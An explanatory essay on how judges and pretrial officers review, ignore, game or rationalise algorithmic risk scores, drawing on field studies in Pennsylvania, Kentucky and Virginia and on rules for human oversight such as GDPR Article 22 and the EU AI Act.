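# What officials' resistance to risk scores shows about human review of AI

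## What is a risk score, and what is the human reviewer supposed to add?

A risk score is a number or category, computed from records, that estimates how likely a person is to have a given outcome within a set time, such as a new arrest or a child's removal from home. Courts and child welfare agencies have used such scores for years, usually as advice. A judge, pretrial officer or caseworker sees the score, or something derived from it, and then makes the decision. This is a form of human review, in which a person checks a single algorithmic output or AI action and has the power to reject it. Lawyers and engineers also call it human-in-the-loop oversight. Researchers have studied officials doing this job long enough to know a good deal about when it works and when it fails.

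*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two tools that recur in that research. COMPAS, from Northpointe, estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years, and judges see the result when deciding on pretrial release or a sentence. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, estimates how likely a child is to leave home within two years because of abuse or neglect. Child welfare workers see that score when deciding which cases to investigate.

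### How Pennsylvania turns a record into a score

Pennsylvania's courts have a simpler tool that a reader can follow from start to finish. A 2010 state law required the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, a legislative agency, to adopt a risk assessment for judges to use at sentencing. The assessment took effect on 1 July 2020, according to the commission's *Risk Assessment* page.

The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) explains the method. Staff used three years of follow-up records on 131,055 people sentenced by the state's courts between 2004 and 2006. They looked for facts associated with reoffending, first one at a time and then together in a logistic regression, which estimates how much each fact shifts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome while the others stay fixed. They kept seven factors: age, gender, number of prior convictions,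 type of prior offences, type of current offence, whether the current case includes several convictions, and any finding of guilt in juvenile court.

Each factor then became points. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), an interview study of the tool's reception, reports that someone under 21 gets 5 points for age and someone over 49 gets none. Being male adds 1. The total runs from 0 to 18, and the Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions* divide it into three categories: low risk (below 5, about 18% of offenders), typical risk (5 to 11, about 78%), and high risk (12 or more, about 4%). The risk is of a new arrest in Pennsylvania within three years that ends in a conviction.

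A 20-year-old man starts with 6 points before anyone has looked at his record. No one under 21 can be rated low risk, because the points for age alone are enough to reach the typical category.

The judge sees very little of this. If the total falls in the low or the high category, the sentencing form carries the words "Additional Information Recommended", and the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general* rules out any mention of which category it was. A judge who takes the advice can order a pre-sentence investigation, which is a report on the offence and the defendant's character, or some other assessment. The recommendation is advisory, and the Commission disavows any use of the tool to increase punishment. The California Courts' *California Rules of Court* (2025) draw a comparable line: results of a risk assessment should not determine whether a defendant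 goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. So in Pennsylvania the decision stays with the judge twice over, once on whether to ask for more information and again on the sentence. (Most of the judges Pruss interviewed ignored the notation.)

The Commission published a table that shows how often such a score is wrong, though for an easier version of the task. It split 45,852 people into a lower-risk and a higher-risk half and compared the forecasts with what happened. In the lower-risk half 3,507 people reoffended, and in the higher-risk half 10,967 did not, so 14,474 forecasts, or 31.6%, were wrong. The adopted cut-offs are different, so this figure is only a rough guide to the error rate of the tool judges now see.

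The same table was part of a dispute about what "wrong" means. A team of students at Carnegie Mellon University, asked by the Commission for an external review, pointed out that 48% of the people in the upper half did not reoffend, and advised the state to use the tool only to identify low risk. The Commission answered that the tool had put 77% of the people who did reoffend in the upper half. Both figures are correct, but the first is a percentage of the people forecast to reoffend and the second is a percentage of those who did. A forecast that nobody would reoffend would have been wrong 15,454 times, only 980 more than the tool. The tool still has some value, since about 15% of the lower half reoffended against 52% of the upper half, and a judge might reasonably want to know which half a defendant is in. A score can therefore carry real information about groups and still be wrong about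 many individuals.

### Why keep a person in the decision

In its formal findings in the Pennsylvania Code, the Commission says that judges tend to overestimate risk, and that professional judgement informed by statistical data is more accurate than judgement or data alone. The second finding is the usual hope for human review, but it is an empirical claim that could be true in some courts but not others.

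An older reason comes from the study of public administration. Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for frontline officials, such as judges, police officers, teachers and social workers, who apply public policy to individual cases. In Lipsky's account, which Green summarises, these officials face a paradox because they must treat everyone equally, which calls for fixed rules, and also respond to the person in front of them, which calls for discretion. Stricter rules leave less room for discretion, and no formula settles the balance. A points table is about as pure a rule as a court could have, and the official who may depart from it is there to supply the discretion.

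Green separates two reasons why policymakers want officials to depart from an algorithm. The first is quality control, since the forecast may be wrong and the official may notice. The official can do this by using private information, meaning facts about a case that the algorithm lacks. For example, none of Pennsylvania's seven factors records whether the defendant has just found work or fallen seriously ill. The second reason is to weigh things that a forecast leaves out altogether. A judge may accept that a shoplifter will probably steal again and still think prison too harsh for the offence. The judge may then improve the decision without correcting the forecast. Anyone counting "errors" therefore has to say whether they mean wrong forecasts or wrong decisions.

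An override is a decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. It is correct when it replaces a wrong recommendation with a right decision, and false when it does the reverse. Two well-known tendencies make people worse at judging when to override. Automation bias is deferring to an automated system with less independent checking than the case needs. Psychologists divide the resulting errors into omission errors, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, where a person follows bad advice despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice even when following it would improve decisions. The same official can show both tendencies, in different cases or with different tools.

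### What the rules ask of a reviewer

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that human review works. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on American risk scores. Each is based on one of three ideas about what the reviewer should do.

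Twenty of the documents, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. They are modeled on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Many of these laws also let a person ask for a human to review the decision afterwards. Such rules mostly don't cover risk scores, because a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision. Almost any human involvement satisfies the letter of the law, even a signature on a printout.

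Fourteen documents go further and call for human discretion, including all ten of the American documents on risk scores. Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a human to make the final decision wherever the likely impact is high. Allegheny County tells the public that its supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions", and Northpointe advises staff to override COMPAS where their professional judgement differs. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court likewise allowed COMPAS at sentencing on condition that judges keep their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds the reasoning circular, and it is hard to disagree, because a score can't improve sentencing if it may never change a sentence.

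The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" review, to rule out reviewers who simply sign off on the algorithm's output. In their guidance on the GDPR, the EU's data protection authorities say oversight must be more than "a token gesture". None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three elements in them. Reviewers need the competence and authority to disagree, an understanding of how the algorithm works, and the ability to consider all the relevant information without relying on the algorithm's answer. Green compares these demands with the experimental evidence and concludes that people mostly cannot meet them. He would shift the main control to the institutions that adopt the tools.

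The EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal when Green wrote about it, now contains the most detailed version of the third idea. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

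Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the law focuses on providers and deals poorly with how a system's design and the setting in which it is used can cause the bias. Article 14 also doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer should catch.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, according to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products such as machinery, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The earlier date applies to courts. The Commission's *Law Enforcement* page of worked examples counts AI-based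 tools that estimate a defendant's likelihood of reoffending as high-risk when criminal courts, police or probation officers use them. It is less clear whether a table of points like Pennsylvania's would qualify as AI under the Act.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

None of these rules makes it possible to tell good review from bad. A little arithmetic does. Suppose the algorithm is wrong in a share *r* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *h* of the wrong outputs and spoils a share *f* of the right ones. Review then removes *r* × *h* errors per case and adds (1 − *r*) × *f*, so it reduces the total only if

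*r* × *h* > (1 − *r*) × *f*.

A reviewer who corrects 40% of an algorithm's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers can reduce or increase the total number of errors, depending on how often the algorithm is wrong. If the algorithm is wrong 10% of the time, then in 100 cases the reviewer fixes 4 of the 10 wrong outputs but spoils an average of 4.5 of the 90 right ones, so errors rise from 10 to 10.5. If the algorithm is wrong 20% of the time, the same reviewer fixes 8 of the 20 wrong outputs and spoils 4 of the 80 right ones, so errors fall from 20 to 16.

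The reviewer was equally skilled in both cases, and only the number of mistakes to find changed. Rearranged, the condition is that *h*/*f* must exceed (1 − *r*)/*r*. If the algorithm is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer's rate of correcting wrong outputs must be more than four times the rate of spoiling right ones. At 10% it must be more than nine times as high, and at 1% more than 99 times. At the 31.6% error rate in Pennsylvania's two-way split, a ratio of about 2.2 would be enough. A reviewer who overrides at random has an *h* equal to *f*, and so helps only if the algorithm is wrong more than half the time.

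A high error rate like the one in Pennsylvania leaves room for improvement only if the reviewer has private information that bears on the outcome, or is better at using the information everyone has. If half the people with a certain record reoffend, and nothing anyone can see at sentencing distinguishes them from the other half, a reviewer can pick out the wrong forecasts only by luck.

Automation bias lowers *h*. It also lowers *f*, since a reviewer who accepts every score never spoils a correct one. Algorithm aversion raises *f* and may also raise *h*, which is why an official who distrusts a bad algorithm can do a lot of good.

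An override rate, taken alone, reveals none of this. The rate is simply the sum of both kinds of override, and very different reviewers can arrive at the same sum. Here are three of them, each with 100 outputs from an algorithm that is wrong 10% of the time:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only wrong outputs | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
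| The reviewer in the example above | 4 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Overrides only right outputs | 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 18.5 |

An auditor who knew only that officials reject 8.5% of recommendations could not tell the best of these from the worst. Yet regulators treat the rate as a sign of quality. Green notes that the EU data protection authorities and the UK's Information Commissioner both warn that a decision should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Their worry is fair, but an official can satisfy the regulators by overriding more often, even at random, which makes decisions worse when the algorithm is fairly accurate. A very low override rate is just as ambiguous, because it may come from an inattentive reviewer or from an algorithm that makes few mistakes.

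The test treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. If each error the reviewer adds does twice the harm of each one removed, the gain in the 20% example disappears, because the 4 added errors do as much harm as the 8 removed would have done. The test also compares review with following the algorithm every time, but an agency may care more about how its staff would do with no algorithm at all. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use the term "synergy" for oversight that passes both comparisons. The person intervenes on bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would separately. Finally, the test requires measuring *h* and *f*, which is possible only if someone can find out afterwards which outputs were right. In sentencing, that is often impossible for the people who went to prison,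 since nobody can observe what they would have done outside.

People now do the same kind of checking on AI systems far more capable than a points table. They approve or reject the steps of agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions such as editing files or running programs, and they sign off on work they could not have produced themselves. The inequality applies there too. As a system makes fewer mistakes, the reviewer has to get better at telling its mistakes from its correct output to be of any use, even though the remaining mistakes may well be harder to see.

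The evidence on how people cope with that is still recent. Research on people supervising machines goes back decades, as Gaube and colleagues point out, but much of it concerns aircraft, nuclear plants and factories. Frontline officials provide one of the longest field records of people who receive an algorithm's judgement on case after case and may reject it each time. How many of its lessons still apply when the output under review is no longer a sum of seven factors that anyone could add by hand?

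## Why do officials ignore scores they are told to consult?

In many American courts, judges don't look at the risk scores they are told to consult, or they look and then carry on as before. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that judges ignore tools that are no use to them. Another is that officials resist tools that threaten their professional standing and let managers monitor them. The difference matters to anyone designing a review process, because a more useful tool would address the first problem but might worsen the second.

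### A notice that Pennsylvania's judges didn't need

Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties about the sentencing tool, along with three probation officers and four current or former staff of the Commission on Sentencing. (These groups add up to 22, but she gives the total as 23.) The interviews with judges lasted between half an hour and two hours and covered how the judges choose a sentence, what training they had received and what they did with the tool's recommendation.

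Only two of the 15 judges regularly consulted the tool. Neither could recall a case in which it had affected the decision it was meant to inform, whether to order a pre-sentence report. Five judges called the tool "useless" or "worthless". In the two most populous counties, Philadelphia and Allegheny, Pruss noticed answers repeating by her third interview. She expected the smaller counties to differ because they had different politics and different practices around pre-sentence reports, but judges there ignored the tool too.

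She traces this to three features of the organisation around the judges, beginning with county habits. The tool can change a sentence only if the notice prompts the judge to order a report and something in the report then changes the judge's mind. But judges already had their own habits: some ordered reports in every trial case, some only in serious ones and some almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half the judges also found the reports unhelpful, and in Philadelphia and Allegheny the reports contain information that a judge can get by talking to the defendant. A judge who obeyed every notice would probably have ordered more reports but passed much the same sentences.

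Obeying could also do harm. A report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence might wait for it in jail. It is hard to see an irrational aversion to algorithms in one judge's refusal to let a defendant "sit 8 more weeks in jail because some computer program said so".

Public protest had also led the Commission to cut back the tool. Between 2017 and 2019 the Commission received more than 100 public testimonies, overwhelmingly negative. Critics argued that the tool would perpetuate racial bias, and probation officers objected to the extra work. State law still required the Commission to adopt something, so it removed the most disputed parts one by one. An earlier version showed judges the defendant's score and where it fell among other people's scores. The final version shows only the notice in a small box, or "NA" if the risk is typical.

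Activists counted the weakened tool as a victory. They had exercised a kind of institutional oversight, meaning control over whether and how an organisation uses a system. This limited the tool's influence more than any judge's decision in a particular case did.

The last of Pruss's three causes is poor information. All but two of the judges had some misconception about the tool. Several asked her to show them where the recommendation appears on the sentencing form. One didn't believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. The Commission had planned six months of training from January 2020, but its staff told Pruss that the pandemic had derailed their information campaign. More sessions might not have helped much, since one judge was attending an online judicial education session in the background while talking to Pruss.

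### How much of this was distrust?

Pruss argues that a lack of confidence in the algorithm, psychologists' usual explanation for algorithm aversion, was a secondary reason that judges in Pennsylvania ignored risk scores. About half the judges she interviewed worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, and others raised racial bias or thought the tool inferior to an experienced judge. But these doubts tended to come up later in the interview, after she had started probing for concerns.

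A narrow majority of the judges supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process. More than half wanted different information at sentencing, such as evidence on how different sentences affect reoffending, or an explanation of how the tool arrives at its result. A general distrust of algorithms can't explain why, of the four judges who openly championed other risk tools, only one claimed to consult this one regularly. A self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment preferred a longer assessment from Ohio that the local probation department already used, calling it "shinier and faster".

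The study is limited by its low response rate. Pruss interviewed 15 of the 86 judges she approached, or 17%. She argues that these volunteers probably knew more about risk tools than their colleagues did, and that the judges she missed would have used the tool even less. That is plausible, especially since some judges declined to take part because they knew so little about it. But her argument does less to show that the judges gave their real reasons for not using the tool. Nine judges remarked, without prompting, that judges don't like being told what to do, and none thought this was true of themselves. A judge who resents a tool as an intrusion may find it easier to tell a researcher that the tool is unhelpful than to admit the resentment, and may sincerely believe that it is unhelpful.

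Pruss also discloses that she has taken part in activism against such technology. Two paid consultants from the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration, which had testified against the tool, advised her on the questions. But her main finding doesn't depend on the interviews alone. The Commission's own analysis found no change in how often judges ordered reports once the tool was in place. That analysis dates from 2021, so it covers a short period when the pandemic was disrupting the courts, but it measures what judges did and is consistent with what they told Pruss.

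### Fear of losing skill and of being watched

Brayne and Christin (2020) offer a different explanation in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, based on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court, where they could watch people at work as well as question them. In both places, advocates presented the algorithms as more objective and efficient than human judgement, but police officers and legal professionals resented them. They feared deskilling, because experience counts for less once a machine supplies the judgement. They also feared managerial surveillance, because a system that guides workers' decisions can also give managers a record of those decisions.

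The main response was foot-dragging, which means complying slowly or only in form without openly refusing. (Some also obscured the data that the systems relied on.)

Christin's *Algorithms in practice* (2017) compares criminal justice with web journalism and finds a similar gap in both between what the algorithms were for and what people did with them. She uses the term "decoupling" for cases where an organisation officially has a new tool but daily work goes on much as before. Both journalists and legal professionals kept algorithms at a distance by foot-dragging, gaming and open criticism. Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017) reports that many of the judges and prosecutors did not use the tools and questioned their reliability.

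*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) summarizes research finding that judges in one courtroom saw the scores as oversight that deskilled them, and so effectively ignored the scores. The comparison with journalism is useful because newsrooms have no tradition of judicial independence. If journalists and court staff respond the same way, the cause is unlikely to be peculiar to judges.

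Police officers were under more direct pressure to use the algorithms than legal professionals, who could ignore them without consequences. Brayne and Christin relate this difference to the closer managerial oversight in the police. An officer whose superiors check up on him has to resist by dragging his feet, whereas a judge can leave the form unread.

If officials ignore scores mainly because they fear deskilling, a better and more prominent tool should meet more resistance, because it threatens more of their work, whereas if they ignore scores mainly because they find them useless, a better tool should win them over. The Pennsylvania judges who liked the Ohio assessment offer some support for the second prediction. But even those who received reports containing a detailed risk assessment told Pruss that the reports had never dramatically changed their minds about a sentence, so they may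 have liked the tool without being much influenced by it.

Pruss looked for the fears that Brayne and Christin describe and found some, particularly in Philadelphia. One judge said within ten seconds of the interview starting that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Still, nearly all the judges reported following the state's sentencing guidelines, which restrict their discretion much more than an advisory notice does. Pruss also found no sign that anyone was using the tool to monitor them.

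Fear of surveillance therefore explains resistance much better in a police department with a chain of command than in the case of a Pennsylvania trial judge with a box that nobody audits. Fear of deskilling is harder to rule out, because a judge can feel it without having a manager. The earlier version of the tool, which included scores and distributions, might well have provoked more of it. Uselessness may look like the reason Pennsylvania judges ignored the tool partly because the protests had already led to the removal of whatever a judge could have found threatening.

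The two accounts also overlap. Brayne and Christin argue that algorithms move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation, and Pruss found unexpected support for this. In counties where the pre-sentence report includes a longer risk assessment, probation officers have wide discretion in preparing it. In one county they recommend a specific sentence, so a judge who ignored the Commission's tool could still be following an officer who had consulted another one. In *Risk Roulette*, a dissertation on pretrial tools, Robson (2024) makes the related criticism that research explaining adherence by judges' demographics and attitudes to technology leaves out the laws, policies and procedures that determine what a judge can do with a score.

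### What the records show in Kentucky and Virginia

Interviews and observation can suggest why officials ignore a score, but they don't reliably show how often it happens. Some of the best data on that comes from Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Stevenson (2018) examined records of more than one million criminal cases there in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. Judges set bail quite differently after the law, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly. Both changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits.

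The share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, according to The Intercept (2020). More than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* estimates that the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the recommendations in every case. It rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without monetary bail, and so overruled the default attached to the score almost two thirds of the time. The overall release rate is higher, presumably because many defendants manage to pay bail. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges rejected the pretrial service's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

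Kentucky's judges were already releasing 63% of low- and moderate-risk defendants before they had to consult the score. A judge who ignored every score could still have agreed with the scores about release in most of these cases, so agreement with an algorithm is poor evidence that anyone has used it.

Surveys have the same problem. Esthappan cites a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues in which 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with pretrial tools' recommendations. That may well be true, but judges could have made many of the same decisions without the tool. A better sign that officials use a score is that their decisions change when they receive it, especially if the change depends on what the score is.

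By that standard, Kentucky's judges did use the scores at first. The Intercept reports that the effect was greater for defendants whom the tool rated low or moderate risk, which suggests that judges were responding to the ratings as well as becoming more lenient in general. This early response is hard to explain if judges never noticed the tool or had a fixed objection to all such tools.

The reason the response faded is less clear. Esthappan connects the decline with waning support for the tool from the court bureaucracy. If that is right, judges used the score as long as others in the court system cared whether they did. But the timing could also be explained by judges trying the recommendations, seeing missed court dates and pretrial crime rise, and changing their minds. We can't tell from the figures alone which explanation is right.

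Virginia was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines with the aim of keeping the lowest-risk drug and property offenders out of prison. In 2016, 46% of the offenders who qualified for the assessment scored as low risk, which made them eligible for an alternative sentence. Of these, 58% did not receive one. Judges and judicial circuits varied enormously in how they used the result. The American Constitution Society (2018) describes similar variation among judges who decide on release, with some following the recommendations most of the time and others only rarely.

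A judge can read the score, believe it and still have no adequate alternative to imprisonment, so the 58% is not the share of cases in which a judge ignored the score. In a survey, a strong majority of Virginia's judges said their area lacked adequate alternatives, and the use of alternative sentences varied substantially with the local supply of behavioural health services. Where no alternative is available, neither a better forecast nor a more attentive judge would change the decision.

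The same survey found other reasons. Some judges were not fully aware that the assessment was available, which is unsurprising given that Virginia offered almost no training in it. A strong majority agreed that judges should consider the risk of reoffending when they sentence eligible offenders, but a sizable minority were very uncomfortable with using risk assessment to do so. One judge likened consulting the worksheets to going to a psychic and admitted to paying them very little attention.

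### Three ways to ignore a score

An official who seems to ignore a score may never have seen it, may have seen it and found it useless, or may reject it on principle. All three happened in Pennsylvania, often in combination. Court records can't easily distinguish them, because each can lead to decisions that don't depend on the score. What might help depends on which reasons apply, because the official was paying attention to different things in each case.

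Some Pennsylvania judges didn't know where the recommendation appeared on the form. They can't have rejected output they never considered, and they decided as they would have without the tool. An auditor who counted every mismatch between recommendation and decision as an override would be recording reviews that never took place. The obvious remedies are practical, such as a more prominent notice or better training.

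The effect of this inattention depends on what happens by default. A risk score in a courtroom has no effect until a judge acts on it, so an unread score changes nothing. But other systems carry out their output unless a person stops them, and the same inattention would let every output through, including the wrong ones.

A judge who reads the notice a few times, finds it useless and stops reading it has judged the tool as a whole, and that judgement can be reasonable. People who worked in the four courts that Esthappan studied said pretrial hearings most often lasted about five minutes. A judge with that little time has good reason to skip anything that never changes the decision. But if the tool one day produces an output that should change it, a judge who has stopped reading will miss it. More useful information may get judges to start reading again. Over half of the judges in Pruss's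 study could describe what they would have preferred to see, and a designer could use those descriptions.

A judge who rejects risk scores on principle, believing that no formula should influence a sentence, may have read the whole manual and may understand the tool better than its supporters do. But this judge doesn't consider whether the forecast is right for a particular defendant, and so gives a correct forecast no more weight than a wrong one. Making the tool more accurate or the score more prominent on the form won't change that. The objection may also be sound. A judge who believes that courts should punish people for what they have done, not for what they might do, is using the discretion that lawmakers chose to leave with judges.

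In principle, an agency could find out why judges ignore a score by changing one thing at a time. Moving the notice to the top of the form should affect only the judges who had never seen it. Replacing the notice with the information judges asked for should affect those who had found it useless. If decisions still don't change, the remaining explanations are a principled objection, a settled habit or, as in Virginia, a lack of other options for the defendant.

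## How do officials adjust scores or use them to justify decisions already made?

Officials who fill in a risk tool can't ignore its score the way a judge can when someone else has already produced it, but they can change the tool's inputs or recorded result to get the answer they want. Researchers call this gaming. Other officials leave the score alone, decide the case on other grounds, and then cite the score if it agrees with them or find fault with it if it doesn't, which is post-hoc rationalization. Both practices leave records that can look just like those of a careful review.

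### Filling in Virginia's pretrial tool

Pretrial officers interview defendants after arrest and prepare a report for the judge who decides on release. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) gives an unusually detailed account of how they work. Riley interviewed 74 people in and around pretrial services, visited eight jurisdictions, shadowed officers, attended bail hearings and went into two jails. The first 26 interviewees were supervisors and data analysts in 11 states. The other 48 were in Virginia, and most of those were pretrial officers or supervisors. Every pretrial agency in Virginia uses the same database and the same risk tool, which is separate from the one the state's judges use at sentencing.

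Under the official procedure, an officer records a fixed set of facts about the defendant, each worth a set number of points, and the total determines a risk level. A table called the Praxis combines that level with the type of charge, such as a violent misdemeanour or driving under the influence, to give a recommendation to release or detain. The officer can pass this recommendation on to the court or recommend something else and explain why.

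Some of the facts used in a risk score come from an interview in jail. Jail staff control who gets interviewed, so a guard who never uses the software may still affect the result. Pretrial officers in one jurisdiction suspected that guards were reporting made-up refusals to avoid arranging interviews. Some guards asked defendants whether they wanted to talk to the pretrial agency without explaining what the interview was for. A defendant who misses the interview gets no score, and a public defender told Riley that courts hold a note about non-cooperation against the client. One pretrial manager tried to settle the matter with the sheriff and concluded that little could be done.

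If the interview takes place, the officer has to turn the conversation into answers on the form. One officer explained that a defendant counts as employed if they work 20 hours a week or are the main carer for a child or another relative. He thought the question was about whether the person's time had some structure, so he didn't care whether they paid tax on their wages. A colleague in the same agency told Riley that the threshold was 30 hours and that odd jobs didn't count. A defendant who works 25 hours a week is therefore employed if the first officer fills in the form and unemployed if the second one does.

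The question about drug abuse is just as vague. Virginia's manual lists possible signs of a history of abuse, including repeated use of illegal drugs, drug convictions and treatment "in the past", but doesn't say how far back officers should look. One officer looks for firm evidence such as a conviction or a failed drug test. An officer elsewhere relies on what defendants tell her, and has learned to ask follow-up questions because "a while" can mean two or three years to her and three days to someone with an addiction.

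None of this is gaming, since honest officers can disagree about a vague question. But vague questions make gaming easy, because an officer who wants a different answer can often find a defensible one. One officer said that when a defendant is close to the line between a recommendation for release and one against it, the officer goes back to the employment and drug questions to "play with it and change it to see where it falls". The recommendation usually stays the same. When it changes, the officer said, "I will give it to them if I think it is legitimate", though sometimes the officer doesn't.

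This officer seems to be doing some legitimate checking and some gaming. Trying both answers to a doubtful question to see whether the doubt matters is good practice, and a statistician would call it a sensitivity check. Choosing an answer because of the recommendation it produces is gaming, because the officer has already decided the case and is using the tool to justify the decision.

It is hard to know how common this is. Riley reports that many pretrial workers admitted to knowingly intervening in ways that would shift the tool's inputs or outputs, but she didn't set out to count how often they did so. Officers may also be reluctant to admit it to a researcher. Her study is good evidence that workers game the tool and of how they do it, but weak evidence of how much this changes the scores judges receive.

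### Getting round the limit on overrides

An officer who disagrees with the recommendation can also override it openly. The manual from the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services has separate entries for the Praxis recommendation, the staff recommendation, and the officer and date, so the file shows both recommendations. But state guidelines limit overrides to 15% of recommendations.

European data protection authorities suspect reviewers who agree with an algorithm too often, while Virginia's guideline is aimed at frequent overrides. Neither rule depends on whether the overrides are correct. If the tool were wrong in 20 cases out of 100, an officer who spotted every error could openly correct only 15 under Virginia's guideline.

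Officers can also easily get round the guideline by writing to the court about "mitigating/aggravating" circumstances without recording an override. An officer who has used up the 15% can leave a recommendation for release in place and add a paragraph of reasons to detain. The judge will probably understand that the officer favors detention, but the log will show that the officer agreed with the tool.

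Where no formal override exists, officers find other ways to influence decisions. In one court system, the head of pretrial services has found a way to add narratives written by her supervisors to the papers that judges review. The person who told Riley about this said the narratives were "not based in science or best practices".

Kentucky has gone furthest in limiting officials' discretion over scores. Staff in state-run call centres calculate them with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that requires no interview, so they cannot reinterpret a defendant's answers. But the state's Supreme Court directs pretrial officers to write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug use, and an officer can influence the judge by choosing what to emphasise. Kentucky seems to be another case of the pattern Brayne and Christin describe, in which discretion moves somewhere harder to see.

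Officials' choices can also affect the scores of tools that don't use an interview. The Public Safety Assessment counts prior violent convictions, but someone has to decide which local offences are violent. A pretrial manager in another state told Riley that counties there made such choices separately, with little guidance, so comparing their scores meant "comparing apples to oranges".

Some Virginia officers never override the tool. One told Riley that it works best when staff leave it alone. An officer in a neighbouring jurisdiction overrode it so often that the state questioned him, though it never sanctioned him.

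Officers give mixed reasons for overriding scores. One is reluctant to recommend release for a homeless daily heroin user with no family because she expects the person to end up back in jail or dead. Pretrial tools generally forecast missed court dates and new arrests, not overdoses, so she is weighing a harm that the tool was never meant to measure. Another officer adds a supervised release plan when someone with no criminal record faces an arson charge, because the lack of a record leaves little to go on.

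Others admitted that they were protecting themselves. One officer won't recommend release for people accused of sexual offences against children, even though many of them have no record, because of "the optics of the charge". Another recommends against release in rape cases and would rather "let the judge override me", so that nobody can blame the pretrial office if the defendant rapes someone else. One agency prints a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendation is auto-generated and doesn't reflect the opinion of anyone there. It adopted this policy after prosecutors had made officers feel personally blamed for what the tool recommended. Because of the disclaimer, judges can't assume that an officer who could have overridden a recommendation agrees with it.

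Riley proposes four attributes for telling these behaviours apart. Formality is how far rules, policies or conventions govern the behaviour. Traceability is whether it leaves a record, and whether that record is linked to a particular officer. Observability is who can see it, for example the judge or the public. Enforceability is whether it breaks an explicit rule. She calls all the behaviours overrides, although only the first in this table openly replaces the tool's recommendation:

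| Behaviour | Formality | Traceability | Observability | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written override | Set procedure | Logged with officer and date | The court sees it | Counts towards the 15% |
| Narrative note | Permitted, with few rules | Recorded as text | The court sees it | Doesn't count towards the 15% |
| Re-entered answers | No procedure | Final answers look like any others | The court sees only the result | Breaks a rule only if an answer is clearly false |

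The state limits only overrides, the most visible of the three practices. A stricter limit might lower the recorded override rate by pushing officers towards notes and re-entered answers. Enforcing the rules on all three would require watching officers much more closely, and Riley warns that this would reduce their autonomy, which can be useful when a defendant's case is unusual. The attributes do not include an officer's motive or whether the change favours release or detention. Riley points out that officers with similar motives can reach opposite decisions. For example, one might recommend jail for a person with an addiction, while another might recommend release and counselling.

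### When tinkering repairs the tool

Like pretrial officers, the court officers in earlier research summarised by Esthappan "criteria tinker" with risk assessments, adjusting them until the output is closer to their own evaluation. One of the studies he cites, *Negotiated Risk* (Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Turnbull, 2009), draws on 71 interviews with criminal justice professionals, who resisted the tools in some respects and welcomed them in others. They used their discretion partly to reduce what they saw as the tools' discriminatory effects, but they also liked the tools because a supposedly objective score is easier to defend in public. These attitudes are in tension, because an adjusted score looks just as objective as an unadjusted one.

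Brayne and Christin found that police and legal professionals resisted algorithms mainly through foot-dragging and "data obfuscation." Riley gives the example of police officers who tamper with the antennae on patrol cars so that managers can't hear their conversations. These officers want to hide their own conduct, whereas a pretrial officer who re-enters answers wants a different result for a defendant. In both cases, people under supervision have some control over the data that a supervisor would need to check their work.

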